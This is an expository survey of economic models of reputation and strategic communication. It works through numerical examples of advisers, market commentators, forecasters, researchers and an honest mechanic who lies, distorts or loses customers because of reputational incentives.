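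In an example from Atakan and colleagues, b = 1, there are ten decisions, and the receiver has a 90% chance of being biased. Each decision has four times the stakes of the one before, so the last carries about 75% of the total and the first six together carry 0.4%. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, a biased receiver always hides her bias in the first six decisions, then begins to randomize over whether to hide it. As long as she keeps acting unbiased, the sender's estimate of the chance that she is unbiased rises from 10% to 50% by the last decision. He tells the truth throughout unless she reveals her bias.

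The sender wants even a biased receiver to know the state, because her action then at least moves with it. Exposing her early would end communication that benefits them both. In the friend-and-enemy example, by contrast, talking to an exposed enemy has no value to the receiver, so she loses nothing by exposing him early, and starting very small works against her.

Atakan and colleagues get their result by considering only equilibria in which past play matters solely through the receiver's reputation, and choosing the one with the highest payoffs. They also assume that neither side minds waiting, so both would like to spread the relationship over as many periods as possible. That is hard to take literally when three-quarters of the business is left until the end. The broader idea doesn't depend on advice, though. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, study it in trust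 games where a principal chooses the size of each project without knowing the agent's type.

### When a lie can pass for a mistake

A market commentator can do better than the enemy, because everyone expects him to be wrong some of the time. *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders* (Klumpp 2006) describes how someone with good news about an asset could profit twice if the market trusted him. He sells the asset and announces bad news. The price falls, and he profits by buying back what he sold. He then buys more and profits again when the good news comes out.

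In Bénabou and Laroque's setting, as Klumpp restates it, an asset is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The commentator has a private signal that is right with a known probability above 1/2. He is either honest and always reports his signal, or an opportunist who reports whatever pays best. When the asset's value becomes known, the market learns whether the report was right, but not whether it matched his signal.

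Call the accuracy of the signal a. Let p be the probability that the commentator is honest, y the probability that an opportunist lies, and q = 1 − (1 − p)y the chance that a report is sincere, as before. A report can be right in two ways: it may be sincere and based on a correct signal, or it may be a lie based on a wrong signal. Its chance of being right is therefore

Q = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

Bayes' rule then gives his reputation once the asset's value is known:

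- after a correct report, pa / Q
- after a wrong report, p(1 − a) / (1 − Q).

If a is 1, the second expression is zero, so a single lie reduces the commentator's reputation to zero, as in the example with the enemy. If a is below 1, even an honest commentator is sometimes wrong, so a wrong report lowers his reputation, but not to zero.

If traders set the price equal to the asset's expected value, it is Q after a "high" report and 1 − Q after a "low" one. Suppose an opportunist can trade one unit after he speaks without moving the price, and that his signal is high, so the asset is worth a to him. He expects to earn a − Q if he reports truthfully and buys, and a − (1 − Q) if he reports "low" and buys. Lying therefore gains him 2Q − 1, which has the same form as the enemy's gain. With a low signal, he reports "high" and sells, so he lies in both directions, whereas the seller exaggerates only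 when the item is bad.

To see how imperfect information affects honesty, suppose the commentator has a reputation of 3/4 and will speak twice. He can trade one unit the first time and five units the second. If his signal is always right, he tells the truth the first time. A lie would gain him 1, but he would lose the chance to mislead the market when five units are at stake, which is worth 1.25.

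If his signal is right 80% of the time, he lies 45% of the time at the first date. Traders allow for this, and the price after his report is about 0.73 or 0.27. When his signal is high, he earns 0.07 on average by telling the truth and buying at 0.73, and 0.53 by lying and buying at 0.27, a gain of 0.465. A wrong report leaves him with a reputation of 56% and a correct one raises it to 82%. That difference is worth 0.775 to him at the second date. Lying raises his chance of being wrong from 20% to 80%, so its expected cost is 0.6 × 0.775 = 0.465, which equals the gain from lying.

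One in five of his lies turns out to be correct because his signal was wrong. He then loses money on the trade, but his reputation rises.

Larger future stakes would make him lie less often, but they could not make him completely honest. If traders were sure that even an opportunist would report his signal this time, they would treat any error as an honest one and his reputation would not fall. He would then have no reason to tell the truth. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, make this argument for a wide class of games, but only for Markov perfect equilibria, in which behavior depends on the past only through the player's reputation.

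### How long the commentator can go on

An opportunist who has lied once can rebuild his reputation and lie again. In the example, a wrong report lowers the commentator's reputation from 75% to 56%. If he kept lying at the same rate and traders kept allowing for it, two correct reports in a row would raise his reputation to 74%. Bénabou and Laroque conclude that an insider can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

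The speed at which traders find him out depends heavily on how often he lies. It is easiest to measure in odds, so that a reputation of 75% is 3 to 1. With a signal that is right 80% of the time, a commentator who lies in 45% of his reports sees his odds halve about every 4 reports, on average. One who lies in 10% of them is right 74% of the time instead of 80%, and his odds take about 66 reports to halve. He lies between four and five times less often, but detection takes some seventeen times as long. (Both figures assume that traders know the rate at which an opportunist lies. In equilibrium it would change with his reputation.)

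The opportunist's reputation still disappears in the end, as reputations under noisy monitoring tend to, because he never stops lying altogether. Cripps and colleagues report that in Bénabou and Laroque's model he eventually reveals his type in every Markov perfect equilibrium. He is never fully found out, since the market still gives him some chance of being honest after any finite number of reports, but that chance approaches zero as the reports accumulate.

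As traders come to trust him less, his reports move the price less, so each lie does less harm and earns him less. Once they know he is an opportunist, his reports no longer affect the price, though he can still trade on his private signal.

The market may learn too slowly for this to be much of a safeguard. Bénabou and Laroque suggest that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify. In the example, a trading ban would work directly because a commentator who cannot trade gains nothing by moving the price. It would also stop him from trading on accurate private information, which can be profitable without deception.

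Competition is another possible remedy, and it doesn't require reputation. Klumpp considers many traders who have independent signals and can trade before and after everyone makes an announcement. If the others tell the truth, their reports together bring the price close to the asset's true value, and one false report hardly changes it. A trader with a high signal therefore does best to buy early, and once he owns the asset he wants the price to rise, so he reports his signal truthfully. Klumpp proves that with enough informed traders, and not too much trading by people who ignore the news, an equilibrium exists in which everyone truthfully reports whether their signal is high or low. They cannot credibly report how sure they are, because everyone would claim to be very sure. The result requires many independent informed traders, so it offers little protection when only one insider has the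 information.

### Who gets the truth and who pays for the lies

When lies are certain to be discovered, an adviser with larger stakes ahead may tell receivers the truth every time until he exploits their trust, and each adviser deceives his receivers at most once. When a lie can pass for a mistake, one adviser may deceive receivers many times, and there may be no period when they can count on his honesty. But each of the commentator's lies does less damage than a lie from a fully trusted enemy, because traders discount what he says from the start.

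In the two-decision example with stakes of 1 and 4, the receiver loses 1.25 if she ignores all advice. If she listens, she loses 0.25 when the adviser is a friend and 2.25 when he is an enemy. Listening therefore reduces her loss by 1 with probability 3/4 and increases it by 1 with probability 1/4. That is better on average, but the whole loss falls on the higher-stakes decision.

If a new receiver arrives each period, the gains and losses fall on different people. The receiver who faces the first decision gets a true report, and the one who faces the second risks being lied to. Cripps and colleagues point out that short-run players in reputation games may care about their place in the queue, and here the seller's ten buyers would all prefer to be among the first eight.

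In the market, people can lose money because of a false report they never read. Someone who has to sell after a falsely gloomy report gets 0.27 for an asset worth 0.8 on average, and the buyer, who may be the commentator, gains the difference.

Honest advisers also lose out, because receivers cannot tell them from dishonest ones. An honest commentator whose signal justifies a price of 0.8 moves the price only to 0.73. When a friend with a reputation of 75% knows the answer is 1, the receiver still chooses 0.75, and he shares her loss. In these examples the honest adviser tells the truth anyway. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) lets a well-meaning adviser choose what to say, and finds that the wish to be trusted later can give even him a reason to lie.

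## The adviser and the forecaster: distorting reports to look unbiased or skilled

Sobel, and later Bénabou and Laroque, assumed that an honest adviser tells the truth. Morris points out that she would have done so even if they had let her choose. Their dishonest adviser lies in both directions, so an honest one loses nothing by being accurate. But many biased advisers lean only one way. A seller always wants a sale, and a lobbyist always wants more money for the same cause. When an honest adviser's evidence favors that side, she sounds biased if she reports it accurately.

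Morris gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist, and will discount her advice on other questions. She cares only about good policy, now and later, and not about her reputation for its own sake, but she may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment. If she would recommend it whatever she had found, the policy maker learns nothing from her recommendation, even when she means it.

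### Why a true report can damage a reputation

In Morris's model, an adviser helps a decision maker with two decisions like those in the friend-and-enemy example. Each time, the state is 0 or 1, and the decision maker picks a number and loses the square of its distance from the state. Like the market commentator, the adviser has only an imperfect signal, which is right with probability a.

Her reputation, p, is now the probability that she is unbiased. An unbiased adviser shares the decision maker's losses, while a biased one always wants the highest possible number. In the examples below, a is 3/4, p starts at 1/2, and a biased adviser cares equally about the two decisions.

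At the second decision nobody has a reputation left to protect. In the informative equilibrium, an unbiased adviser reports her signal and a biased one says "1" whatever she has seen. The decision maker therefore knows that a "0" is sincere, and he picks 1 − a, or 0.25. After a "1" he picks

(1 − p + pa) / (2 − p).

This is 0.75 if he is sure that she is unbiased, 0.58 if p is 1/2, and 0.5 if he is sure that she is biased. Both kinds of adviser want a good reputation going into the second decision, because he then responds more strongly to "1".

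If an unbiased adviser reports truthfully at the first decision, a biased adviser must say "1" more often. Otherwise saying "1" wouldn't harm her reputation, and she would say it every time. In the example, she does say "1" every time, because when her signal is 0, lying raises the decision maker's first number by 0.33 and lowers the second by only 0.21 on average.

Suppose the state turns out to be 1. Of 100 unbiased advisers, 75 will have said "1", as will all 100 biased advisers. An adviser who said "1" is therefore unbiased with probability 75/175, or 43%, down from 50%. If the state turns out to be 0, only 25 of the unbiased advisers will have said "1", so her reputation falls to 25/125, or 20%. An adviser who said "0" has a reputation of 100%, even if she was wrong, because no biased adviser would have said it.

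More generally, let y be the probability that a biased adviser says "1" when her signal is 0. After a correct "1", Bayes' rule gives a reputation of

pa / (pa + (1 − p)[a + (1 − a)y]).

This is below p whenever y is above zero. Morris proves that in every informative equilibrium, "1" lowers the adviser's reputation and "0" raises it, whichever state occurs.

### When an unbiased adviser lies

An unbiased adviser with a signal of 0 has no dilemma, since the truth also helps her reputation. If her signal is 1, she thinks the state is 1 with probability 3/4, so she would like the decision maker to pick 0.75. He will pick 0.58 if she tells the truth and 0.25 if she lies. With squared losses, the lie costs her

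(0.75 − 0.25)² − (0.75 − 0.58)² = 0.222

per unit of stakes at the first decision.

In return, she starts the second decision with a reputation of 100%, and her expected loss there is 0.1875 per unit of stakes. If she had told the truth, her reputation would have been 43% or 20%, and her expected loss would have been 0.2061. The lie therefore reduces her expected loss at the second decision by 0.0186 per unit of stakes. If the first decision has stakes of 1 and the second has stakes of r, she tells the truth as long as 0.0186 × r is at most 0.222, or r is at most about 12.

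In the example, no informative equilibrium remains once r is above about 12, and the first conversation is babbling. Above that level, the unbiased adviser can't keep her reports informative by lying only some of the time, because lying becomes more tempting as she does more of it. If she lied about a tenth of her 1s, "0" would be a weaker sign of a low state, so the decision maker would respond to it less, and the harm from each lie would fall from 0.222 to 0.177. A report of "1" would be a stronger sign of bias, because fewer unbiased advisers would make it, and the gain from lying would rise from 0.0186 to 0.0194.

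Morris proves for the general model that every equilibrium of the first conversation is babbling if the second decision matters enough compared with the first. When the first decision matters somewhat more, there may be equilibria in which an unbiased adviser lies only some of the time. Once it matters enough, there is an equilibrium in which she always tells the truth.

Honest advisers cannot set themselves apart from biased ones if they want to too strongly. This may seem odd, because in standard models of signaling an honest person can set herself apart by doing something that others would not find worthwhile. Here, saying "0" has a drawback only if the decision maker believes it, and the decision maker stops believing it once every honest adviser says it. Biased advisers then have little reason to say "1" either, since it would hurt their reputations and hardly change the decision.

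The threshold also depends on how much biased advisers care about the future. If a biased adviser gives the second decision ten times the weight of the first, she says "1" only 29% of the time when her signal is 0. A "1" is then weaker evidence of bias, so an unbiased adviser tells the truth until r reaches about 48.

A longer relationship does not reliably solve the problem. An unbiased adviser who always told the truth would eventually build a good reputation, but she can build it sooner by lying, and a patient adviser loses relatively little by doing so. Morris shows that when the game is repeated forever, even an extremely patient unbiased adviser may be unwilling to tell the truth every time.

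### Would the decision maker do better to forget?

The decision maker could avoid the problem if he could ignore the first report when judging the second. Morris compares the model with a case in which someone else with the same aims makes the second decision without knowing what happened at the first. When the decision maker can learn about the adviser, a biased adviser may lie less (the discipline effect), and the decision maker has a better idea of whether to trust the adviser at the second decision (the sorting effect). But an unbiased adviser may also lie at the first decision, which Morris calls the political correctness effect.

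In the example, the decision maker's expected loss without advice is 0.25 per unit of stakes, and advice from someone with a 50% reputation reduces it by 0.0208. If he has seen a truthful first round, advice on the second decision reduces it by 0.0253. There is no discipline effect, because a biased adviser says "1" both times anyway. The table shows how much advice reduces his total expected loss over the two decisions when the first has stakes of 1.

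| Stakes of the second decision | He cannot learn about the adviser | He can learn about the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.229 | 0.273 |
| 15 | 0.333 | 0.313 |

When the stakes are 10, the adviser tells the truth and the receiver benefits from learning about her. When the stakes are 15, she babbles at the first decision, so he gets no advice on it and learns nothing about her. If she had told the truth, the figure would have been 0.400.

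The harm is modest because the distortion affects the less important decision. As Morris puts it, reputational concerns then "have an impact exactly when they are least costly." This is less reassuring for an adviser with a long career, since almost any single decision matters little compared with all the later ones combined.

### Loury's account, and how far the model reaches

Morris credits the idea to the economist Glenn Loury, who set it out without a formal model in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994). Loury argues that listeners ask what kind of person would say what they have just heard, and that they are often right to ask. If a community shuns people who offend its values, and those most faithful to the values also most want to stay in good standing, then someone who speaks offensively is less likely to be faithful, because a faithful member would have had more to lose.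 Prudent members who privately disagree on some point therefore keep quiet. Only the community's real opponents then voice the disagreement, which makes the listeners' suspicion more accurate.

One of Loury's examples is the American campus debate of the 1980s over selling shares in companies that did business in South Africa. A liberal university president might have doubted that selling the shares would help black South Africans. But the South African government was the most visible proponent of that view, and a president who argued for it could expect students to think he was obstructing a just cause. Loury suggests that presidents with such doubts found this prospect unpalatable.

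The two accounts differ in what the speaker fears. Loury's speakers fear ostracism, which requires a community that already punishes certain statements. Morris's adviser fears only that people will stop listening to her, and the statement that hurts her reputation is whichever one biased advisers are known to favor. Loury's cases illustrate his account more than they test it, because nobody can observe how many people kept a view to themselves. One case fits poorly, as Loury acknowledges. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 over a speech describing how ordinary Germans had seen Hitler in the 1930s. His critics agreed that he was a lifelong opponent of Nazism, so they could hardly have been inferring his sympathies from the speech.

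Morris's result depends on the bias having one known direction. If half the biased advisers always want a high number and half a low one, neither report is suspicious and an unbiased adviser can tell the truth. This holds only when there are two possible signals. With more, unbiased advisers would shift their reports toward the middle to avoid resembling either kind of biased adviser.

The adviser's signal must also be imperfect. If it were always right, the decision maker could treat any report that did not match the state as proof of bias, and an adviser who cared enough about the second decision would tell the truth.

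### The forecaster who wants to seem skilled

An expert may have no stake in the decision and care only about seeming well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert who makes a forecast to an evaluator, who later compares it with what happened and updates his view of her ability. She may not report exactly what she knows, even though he judges her on accuracy.

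Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled and have signals that are right 90% of the time, while the other half have signals that are right 50% of the time. A forecaster doesn't know whether she is skilled, so she expects her signal to be right 70% of the time. If the evaluator believes that she reports her signal, a correct forecast raises the probability that she is skilled from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to 17%. She therefore wants to give whichever forecast is more likely to be right.

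Now suppose everyone thinks a company's profits are 80% likely to rise, but her signal points to a fall. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a rise is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

A rise is still more likely than a fall. Her expected reputation is 47% if she forecasts a rise and 34% if she forecasts a fall, so she forecasts a rise.

Giving the honest figure of 63% would not help her. The evaluator would know that only a forecaster with a bad signal would give that number, and he would judge her as if she had forecast a fall.

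He can also work out that she would forecast a rise whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her forecast about profits or her skill, and her reputation stays at 50%. That is still better for her than the 34% she could expect from revealing a bad signal. Investors never learn that the chance of a rise was 63% rather than 80%.

Truthful reporting works in this example only if the initial probability of a rise is between 30% and 70%. If the average accuracy of a signal is A, the limits are 1 − A and A. If the initial probability is 60%, for instance, a bad signal makes a fall 61% likely, and she reports it. Her forecasts therefore convey no information when opinion already strongly favors one outcome.

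Real signals also vary in strength, which makes full honesty even harder to sustain. If the evaluator took every report at face value, some reports would offer a better expected reputation than others, and forecasters would send those reports even when their signals differed. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this rules out full honesty unless signals, states and ability are related in a specially balanced way. In their main examples, forecasters shade their reports toward what people already expected, because an evaluator tends to attribute an extreme prediction to a noisy signal.

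In any informative equilibrium, forecasters must therefore use coarse messages, each covering many signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, find that in one natural version of the model, forecasters use at most two messages, however many are available. They can say "up" or "down" but cannot credibly say how strongly they believe it. Judging forecasters by their record therefore makes their forecasts vaguer, which also slows the evaluator's learning about their ability. Advice may be too simple for a related reason. In *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022), competent experts pretend to be ignorant and recommend a simple rule because a more refined one is more likely to make them look incompetent.

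Crawford and Sobel's biased expert also reports only a range, but does so because the sender and receiver want different decisions, whereas here they may agree on every decision.

Morris's adviser, who wants to look unbiased, avoids the suspect report even if it is probably correct and everyone expects it, whereas a forecaster who wants to look skilled moves toward the expected answer, whichever side it favors. A decision maker who hears an unexpected report would therefore need to know whether the speaker wants to look unbiased or skilled.

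Forecasters who know their own ability have less reason to conform, since skilled ones hold stronger views. If the evaluator expects them to state their overall estimate of the outcome, they may even exaggerate it to appear to have precise information. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that competition doesn't change an expert's incentives when experts' signals are independent given the state, even if she cares about how her ability compares with her rivals'. Economists have since looked for evidence of conformity in the careers of financial analysts.

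An evaluator may be able to offset speakers' tendency to report what is expected by rewarding extreme claims. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) considers a judge who must choose between an expert and a quack and has her own signal to check their claims against. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert reports the true state and the quack guesses at random, claiming each state as often as it occurs. The judge sustains this equilibrium by favoring speakers who make extreme claims. However, the expert in this model knows the state exactly, so he can make an extreme claim without risk of being wrong.

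### Proof, commitment and a dislike of lying

Morris suggested that an adviser could be made to report truthfully if she could later prove what signal she had seen. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, shows that proof may not be enough. In the model, a researcher who finds evidence can show it to a university dean or hide it, but he cannot forge it. The dean can't tell whether a silent researcher found nothing or is hiding something.

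Suppose the state is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The dean chooses 0 or 1 and gains 1 if her choice matches the state, so without evidence she chooses 0. Half of researchers are unbiased and share the dean's aims. The other half are biased and gain 2 whenever the dean chooses 1. An unbiased researcher finds conclusive evidence 20% of the time, and a biased one, who looks harder, finds it 40% of the time.

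If a researcher finds proof that the state is 1, he and the dean both want her to choose 1, whether he is biased or not. But for every 20 unbiased researchers who could show her this proof, there are 40 biased ones. Showing it therefore leaves him with a reputation of at most 1/3, while staying silent leaves him with at least 1/2. If the difference between a perfect reputation and none is worth more than 12 to him, he hides the proof and the dean doesn't choose 1, which is worse for both of them.

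Orzach finds that researchers censor themselves in this way only if they care enough about their reputations and biased researchers would be more likely to disclose that kind of evidence if reputation played no role. If unbiased researchers are instead more likely to find evidence, staying silent suggests bias, and a strong concern for reputation can lead both biased and unbiased researchers to disclose everything. This would not help Morris's adviser, because any adviser can claim to have a signal without proving it.

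Commitment can also solve the problem. Before they have any data, some researchers file a pre-analysis plan that states which results they will report. If the dean can see the plan, she can treat anything short of full disclosure as a sign of bias. Researchers who care enough about their reputations then promise to disclose everything, because their reputations depend on a rule she can see. The dean learns nothing more about their motives from the results they later report.

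The plan must be binding, though, and Orzach notes that researchers can rarely make it so on their own. A journal or sponsor may have to require them to publish every planned result and refuse any unplanned one. Commitment can also backfire when researchers care little about their reputations, because a biased researcher can use it to choose more carefully what to hide, much as the seller in the first example would.

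Another possible remedy is a dislike of lying. Lying no longer hurts Morris's adviser once the decision maker stops listening, but an adviser who prefers to tell the truth would still be worse off for lying. Luo and Wolitzky note that even a slight dislike of lying reverses Morris's result in the infinitely repeated game, provided there is also some chance that the adviser is a commitment type who always follows the best rule available to her. Their general theorem then implies that a sufficiently patient adviser earns at least about her commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

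This does not contradict Morris, whose unbiased and biased advisers both choose what to say and don't mind lying. The guarantee concerns an extremely patient adviser's average payoff over the whole game, so it gives little assurance to someone who needs honest advice on one early decision. It also depends on receivers taking the commitment type seriously. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that even slight mistaken skepticism about commitment can eliminate reputation effects in the standard model.

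Morris's adviser gets a second hearing whatever happened at the first, but an honest expert whose customers can go elsewhere may not get another chance.

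## The mechanic: honest experts who lose their customers

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes an honest mechanic who can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine, but the motorist who brings it in cannot. He wants the same repair as she does, so if they met only once, he would make the right one. But each motorist can see which repairs he made for earlier customers, and she thinks there is a small chance that he is a bad mechanic who replaces every engine. This doubt is enough to make a patient, honest mechanic lose nearly all the value of his business.

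### Eight engines in a row

*When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) restates the model. An honest mechanic and his customer each gain u from the right repair and lose w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. The examples below use u = 1 and w = 2.

| Payoff to each of them | Car needs a tune-up | Car needs an engine |
|---|---|---|
| He does a tune-up | 1 | −2 |
| He replaces the engine | −2 | 1 |
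| She does not hire him | 0 | 0 |

The two problems are equally common, and each motorist comes only once. She sees the past repairs but never learns which repairs the cars needed.

If motorists were sure that the mechanic was honest, they would all hire him and he would earn 1 per period. A bad mechanic makes the right repair only half the time, so a motorist who hires him loses 1/2 on average. Let b be the probability that the mechanic is bad. If honest mechanics always make the right repair, a motorist expects to gain (1 − b) − b/2 from hiring, so she hires the mechanic as long as b is at most 2/3.

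Suppose b starts at 1%, so the odds that the mechanic is bad are 1 to 99. A bad mechanic replaces every engine and an honest one replaces half of them, so each replacement doubles those odds. After seven replacements in a row they are 128 to 99, which makes b 56%. After eight they are 256 to 99, or 72%, and customers stop coming. A single tune-up before then would prove him honest, because a bad mechanic never does one.

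A mechanic who could commit to making the right repair every time would lose his customers only if his first eight cars all needed new engines, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

### How trust unravels

Suppose an honest mechanic has made no such commitment. He has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he earns 1 today and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up, he loses 2 today but proves that he is honest. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest and his discount factor is 0.9, his future business is worth 9. He therefore chooses the tune-up, which earns him 7 in total.

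The eighth motorist can work out that an honest mechanic will give her a tune-up and a bad one will give her a new engine, whatever her car needs. She expects to lose 1/2 either way, so she stays away no matter how likely she thinks he is to be honest.

But now a seventh replacement would end his business. After six replacements in a row, he would therefore do a tune-up on the seventh car even if it needed a new engine, so the seventh motorist stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist. Even the first one stays away, although she thinks the mechanic is 99% likely to be honest.

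An honest mechanic can't solve the problem by replacing needed engines only some of the time. Motorists would hire him only if he did it often enough, and each replacement would more than double the odds that he was bad, because honest mechanics would make fewer of them. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) gives a proof that covers this case. Consider the highest value of b at which anyone would hire the mechanic. When b is just below that value, one more replacement pushes b above it and ends his business, so a patient honest mechanic avoids replacing the engine. But then nobody would hire him at that b, which is a contradiction. Wolitzky notes that the result also holds if the bad mechanic is strategic and profits from every engine he replaces.

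### Why patience makes it worse

A less patient mechanic would do better. With a discount factor of 0.7, his future business is worth 2.33, so an unneeded tune-up would earn him 0.33 in total, compared with 1 for replacing the engine. He therefore makes the right repair even when it ends his business, and customers hire him because they can rely on that. This holds for any discount factor below (u + w)/(2u + w), which is 3/4 in the example.

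These calculations assume that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, he can get some work in some equilibria, but his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient. An honest mechanic will replace a needed engine at the critical moment only if he has little to gain by proving his honesty, so in these equilibria customers rarely hire him even after he has proved it.

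The proof method of Ely and colleagues puts an upper limit on what the mechanic can earn. If he does a tune-up on a car that needs an engine, he is 3 worse off today, because he loses 2 instead of gaining 1. He will replace the engine only if his future business is worth at most 3 more after a tune-up than after a replacement. Half of all cars need a tune-up, so before he sees a car, his business can be worth at most 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 more than after a replacement. After eight replacements it is worth nothing, so at the start it is worth at most 8 × 2.5 = 20, however patient he is. If customers had no doubts about him, it would be worth 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 with 0.999.

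| Initial chance that he is bad | Replacements in a row that end his business | Most his business can be worth | Highest average payoff, δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 12.5 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One in a million | 21 | 52.5 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

This count keeps the mechanic's payoff low because it limits how many engines he can replace before he loses his customers. In the chain-store game, a similar count guarantees a patient incumbent a high payoff by limiting how many entrants it has to fight.

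### Once customers leave, they learn nothing more

A mechanic without customers can't improve his record, because an honest mechanic and a bad one look the same when nobody hires them. The next motorist knows no more than the last one did, so she stays away too. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because an entrant who doubts that it will fight enters the market and sees whether it does.

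Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, studies a related problem in which someone with a bad reputation may rationally decide not to try to improve, because few people deal with him and so few would notice. He would work hard to keep a good reputation if he had one. The mechanic is worse off, since he can lose his customers without ever having a bad record.

Forgetting the past does not reliably help. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* considers motorists who see only recent periods. If they see many periods, the problem remains, because past motorists' decisions not to hire lead later ones to stay away. If they see only a few, the mechanic has no reason to distort his repairs, but motorists never learn enough from the record to change their decisions. No intermediate length of memory gives motorists useful information without tempting the mechanic to make the wrong repair.

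### One customer who keeps coming back

Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid these losses when they all have long-run objectives. The example suggests why. Suppose the same motorist brings in her car every period, and she and the mechanic both have a discount factor of 0.9. On her first visit an honest mechanic does a tune-up whatever the car needs, and she expects to lose 1/2. But the tune-up proves that he is honest, and from then on she gains 1 per visit, which is worth 9 to her after discounting. She is 99% likely to get this benefit, so it far outweighs the expected loss on the first visit.

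A motorist who comes only once faces the same expected loss of 1/2, but later customers get the benefit of learning about the mechanic, so each motorist would like someone else to test him first.

Ely and colleagues let the mechanic pay a customer to hire him and let later customers see the payment. If it is large enough to make hiring him worthwhile whatever repair he makes, there is an equilibrium in which an honest mechanic uses it to prove his honesty at the start. In the example, the payment must be worth at least 1/2 to the customer. This works because their bad mechanic follows a fixed rule and never gives money away. A strategic bad mechanic might copy the payment if he expected to sell enough engines afterwards.

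A lasting relationship may not help if the doubt is about the expert's competence. In *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025), a recommender who may have no expertise advises a consumer on a series of purchases. An uninformed recommender's concern for his reputation never benefits the consumer, and if it is strong enough, the market can break down completely even though the consumer is long-lived. In *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting*, an agent wants a principal to keep trying his risky option, whether or not it can ever produce anything of value. Here too, the agent's reputational incentives can be too strong unless both sides coordinate on extremely inefficient behavior.

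### When reputation does harm

Ely and colleagues identify a general class of games in which this happens. In all of them:

- Customers can stay away, and if they do, the record reveals nothing about what the expert would have done.
- They come only if they think it sufficiently likely that the expert will take a "friendly" action, such as making the right repair.
- Some "bad signals" are most likely when the expert is bad, but friendly actions sometimes produce them too. A replaced engine is one example.
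- Whenever the expert could otherwise be willing to take a friendly action, he has an alternative that makes every bad signal less likely and every other signal more likely.
- Customers have no way to punish the expert that is worse for him than staying away.

The last condition matters because a harsher punishment could deter the mechanic from doing unneeded tune-ups. Ely and colleagues give an example in which customers can stay away in two ways, and the threat of the one that is worse for the long-run player keeps that player honest.

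The mechanic's problem would also disappear if motorists could see his whole rule for choosing repairs, including what he would have done if the car had needed a different repair. An honest mechanic could then show his honesty by following the right rule once. But motorists see only the repair he made, and a needed engine replacement looks the same as an unnecessary one.

Feedback on whether the car works afterwards helps, but Ely and colleagues show that their result still holds as long as this feedback is imperfect. Suppose the mechanic's diagnosis is wrong 1% of the time, and a car works only after the repair it really needed. If an honest mechanic follows his diagnosis, an engine replacement that works raises the odds that he is bad by only about 1%, while one that fails multiplies them by 100. He therefore risks much less by replacing an engine when the car needs it. His payoff still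 approaches zero as he becomes more patient, but for any given discount factor, the upper limit on his payoff no longer constrains it when the feedback is accurate enough.

An honest expert can lose his customers even if he has no private information about them. In another example from Ely and colleagues, a teacher's students write evaluations that later students read. Teaching well lowers the teacher's payoff by 1 per student and gives a 90% chance of a good evaluation, which raises it by 2. Teaching poorly gives a 10% chance. The teacher can also manipulate the evaluations, which guarantees a good one but lowers his payoff by 3. In a single term he teaches well and gets 0.8 per student. But if students suspect that he might be someone who always teaches poorly, a patient teacher will manipulate the evaluations rather than risk a bad one that would leave him without students. He then has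 no reason to teach well, so students stay away.

### Why adding good mechanics may not help

Fudenberg and Levine's favorable bound requires customers to believe that the mechanic might be a type worth imitating. In Ely and Välimäki's model, customers consider only honest strategic mechanics and bad ones. Ely and colleagues therefore add a third type, who always makes the right repair regardless of the consequences for him.

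If this third kind makes up more than a third of all mechanics in the example, motorists will hire even if all the others are useless to them. A patient strategic mechanic can then do a tune-up on his first car to prove he is not bad, and earn close to 1 per period from then on.

If both committed kinds are rare, however, the good ones must greatly outnumber the bad ones to have this effect, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer. Even with a hundred committed good mechanics for every bad one, reputation still does harm if both kinds are rare enough. To imitate a good mechanic after a run of replacements, a strategic one would have to replace the next engine if the car needed it, and that replacement would drive his customers away.

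This is consistent with the favorable bound, which guarantees only the payoff from the worst response that customers' observations could not prove wrong. A motorist who stays at home sees no repair, whatever the mechanic would have done, so nothing she sees can prove her wrong and the guarantee is 0. According to Ely and colleagues, Fudenberg and Levine's examples of such low guarantees also had equilibria with high payoffs. The mechanic's game has no such equilibria if the mechanic is very patient and committed good types are rare enough.

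### Doctors, brokers and vehicle inspectors

In a 2004 draft, Ely and colleagues suggest that the model could apply to doctors, stockbrokers and countries deciding whether to ask the International Monetary Fund for help. The model best fits an expert whose clients are suspicious of one particular recommendation, but who would be useless to them if he never made it. A surgeon might fit if patients could see how often he operated but not how many of the operations were necessary. The model applies less well if the same patients return for years, or if they can get reliable information about results.

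*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines vehicle emission inspections in California, where a firm might be tempted to fail cars to sell repairs. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and firms that failed more cars attracted less business. Like the mechanic in the model, an inspector therefore has a reason to avoid the verdict that looks self-serving. But drivers may prefer a lenient inspector to an accurate one, so their choices do not show that they suspected dishonesty. Drivers also cannot easily give up inspections, whereas motorists in the model can give up repairs.

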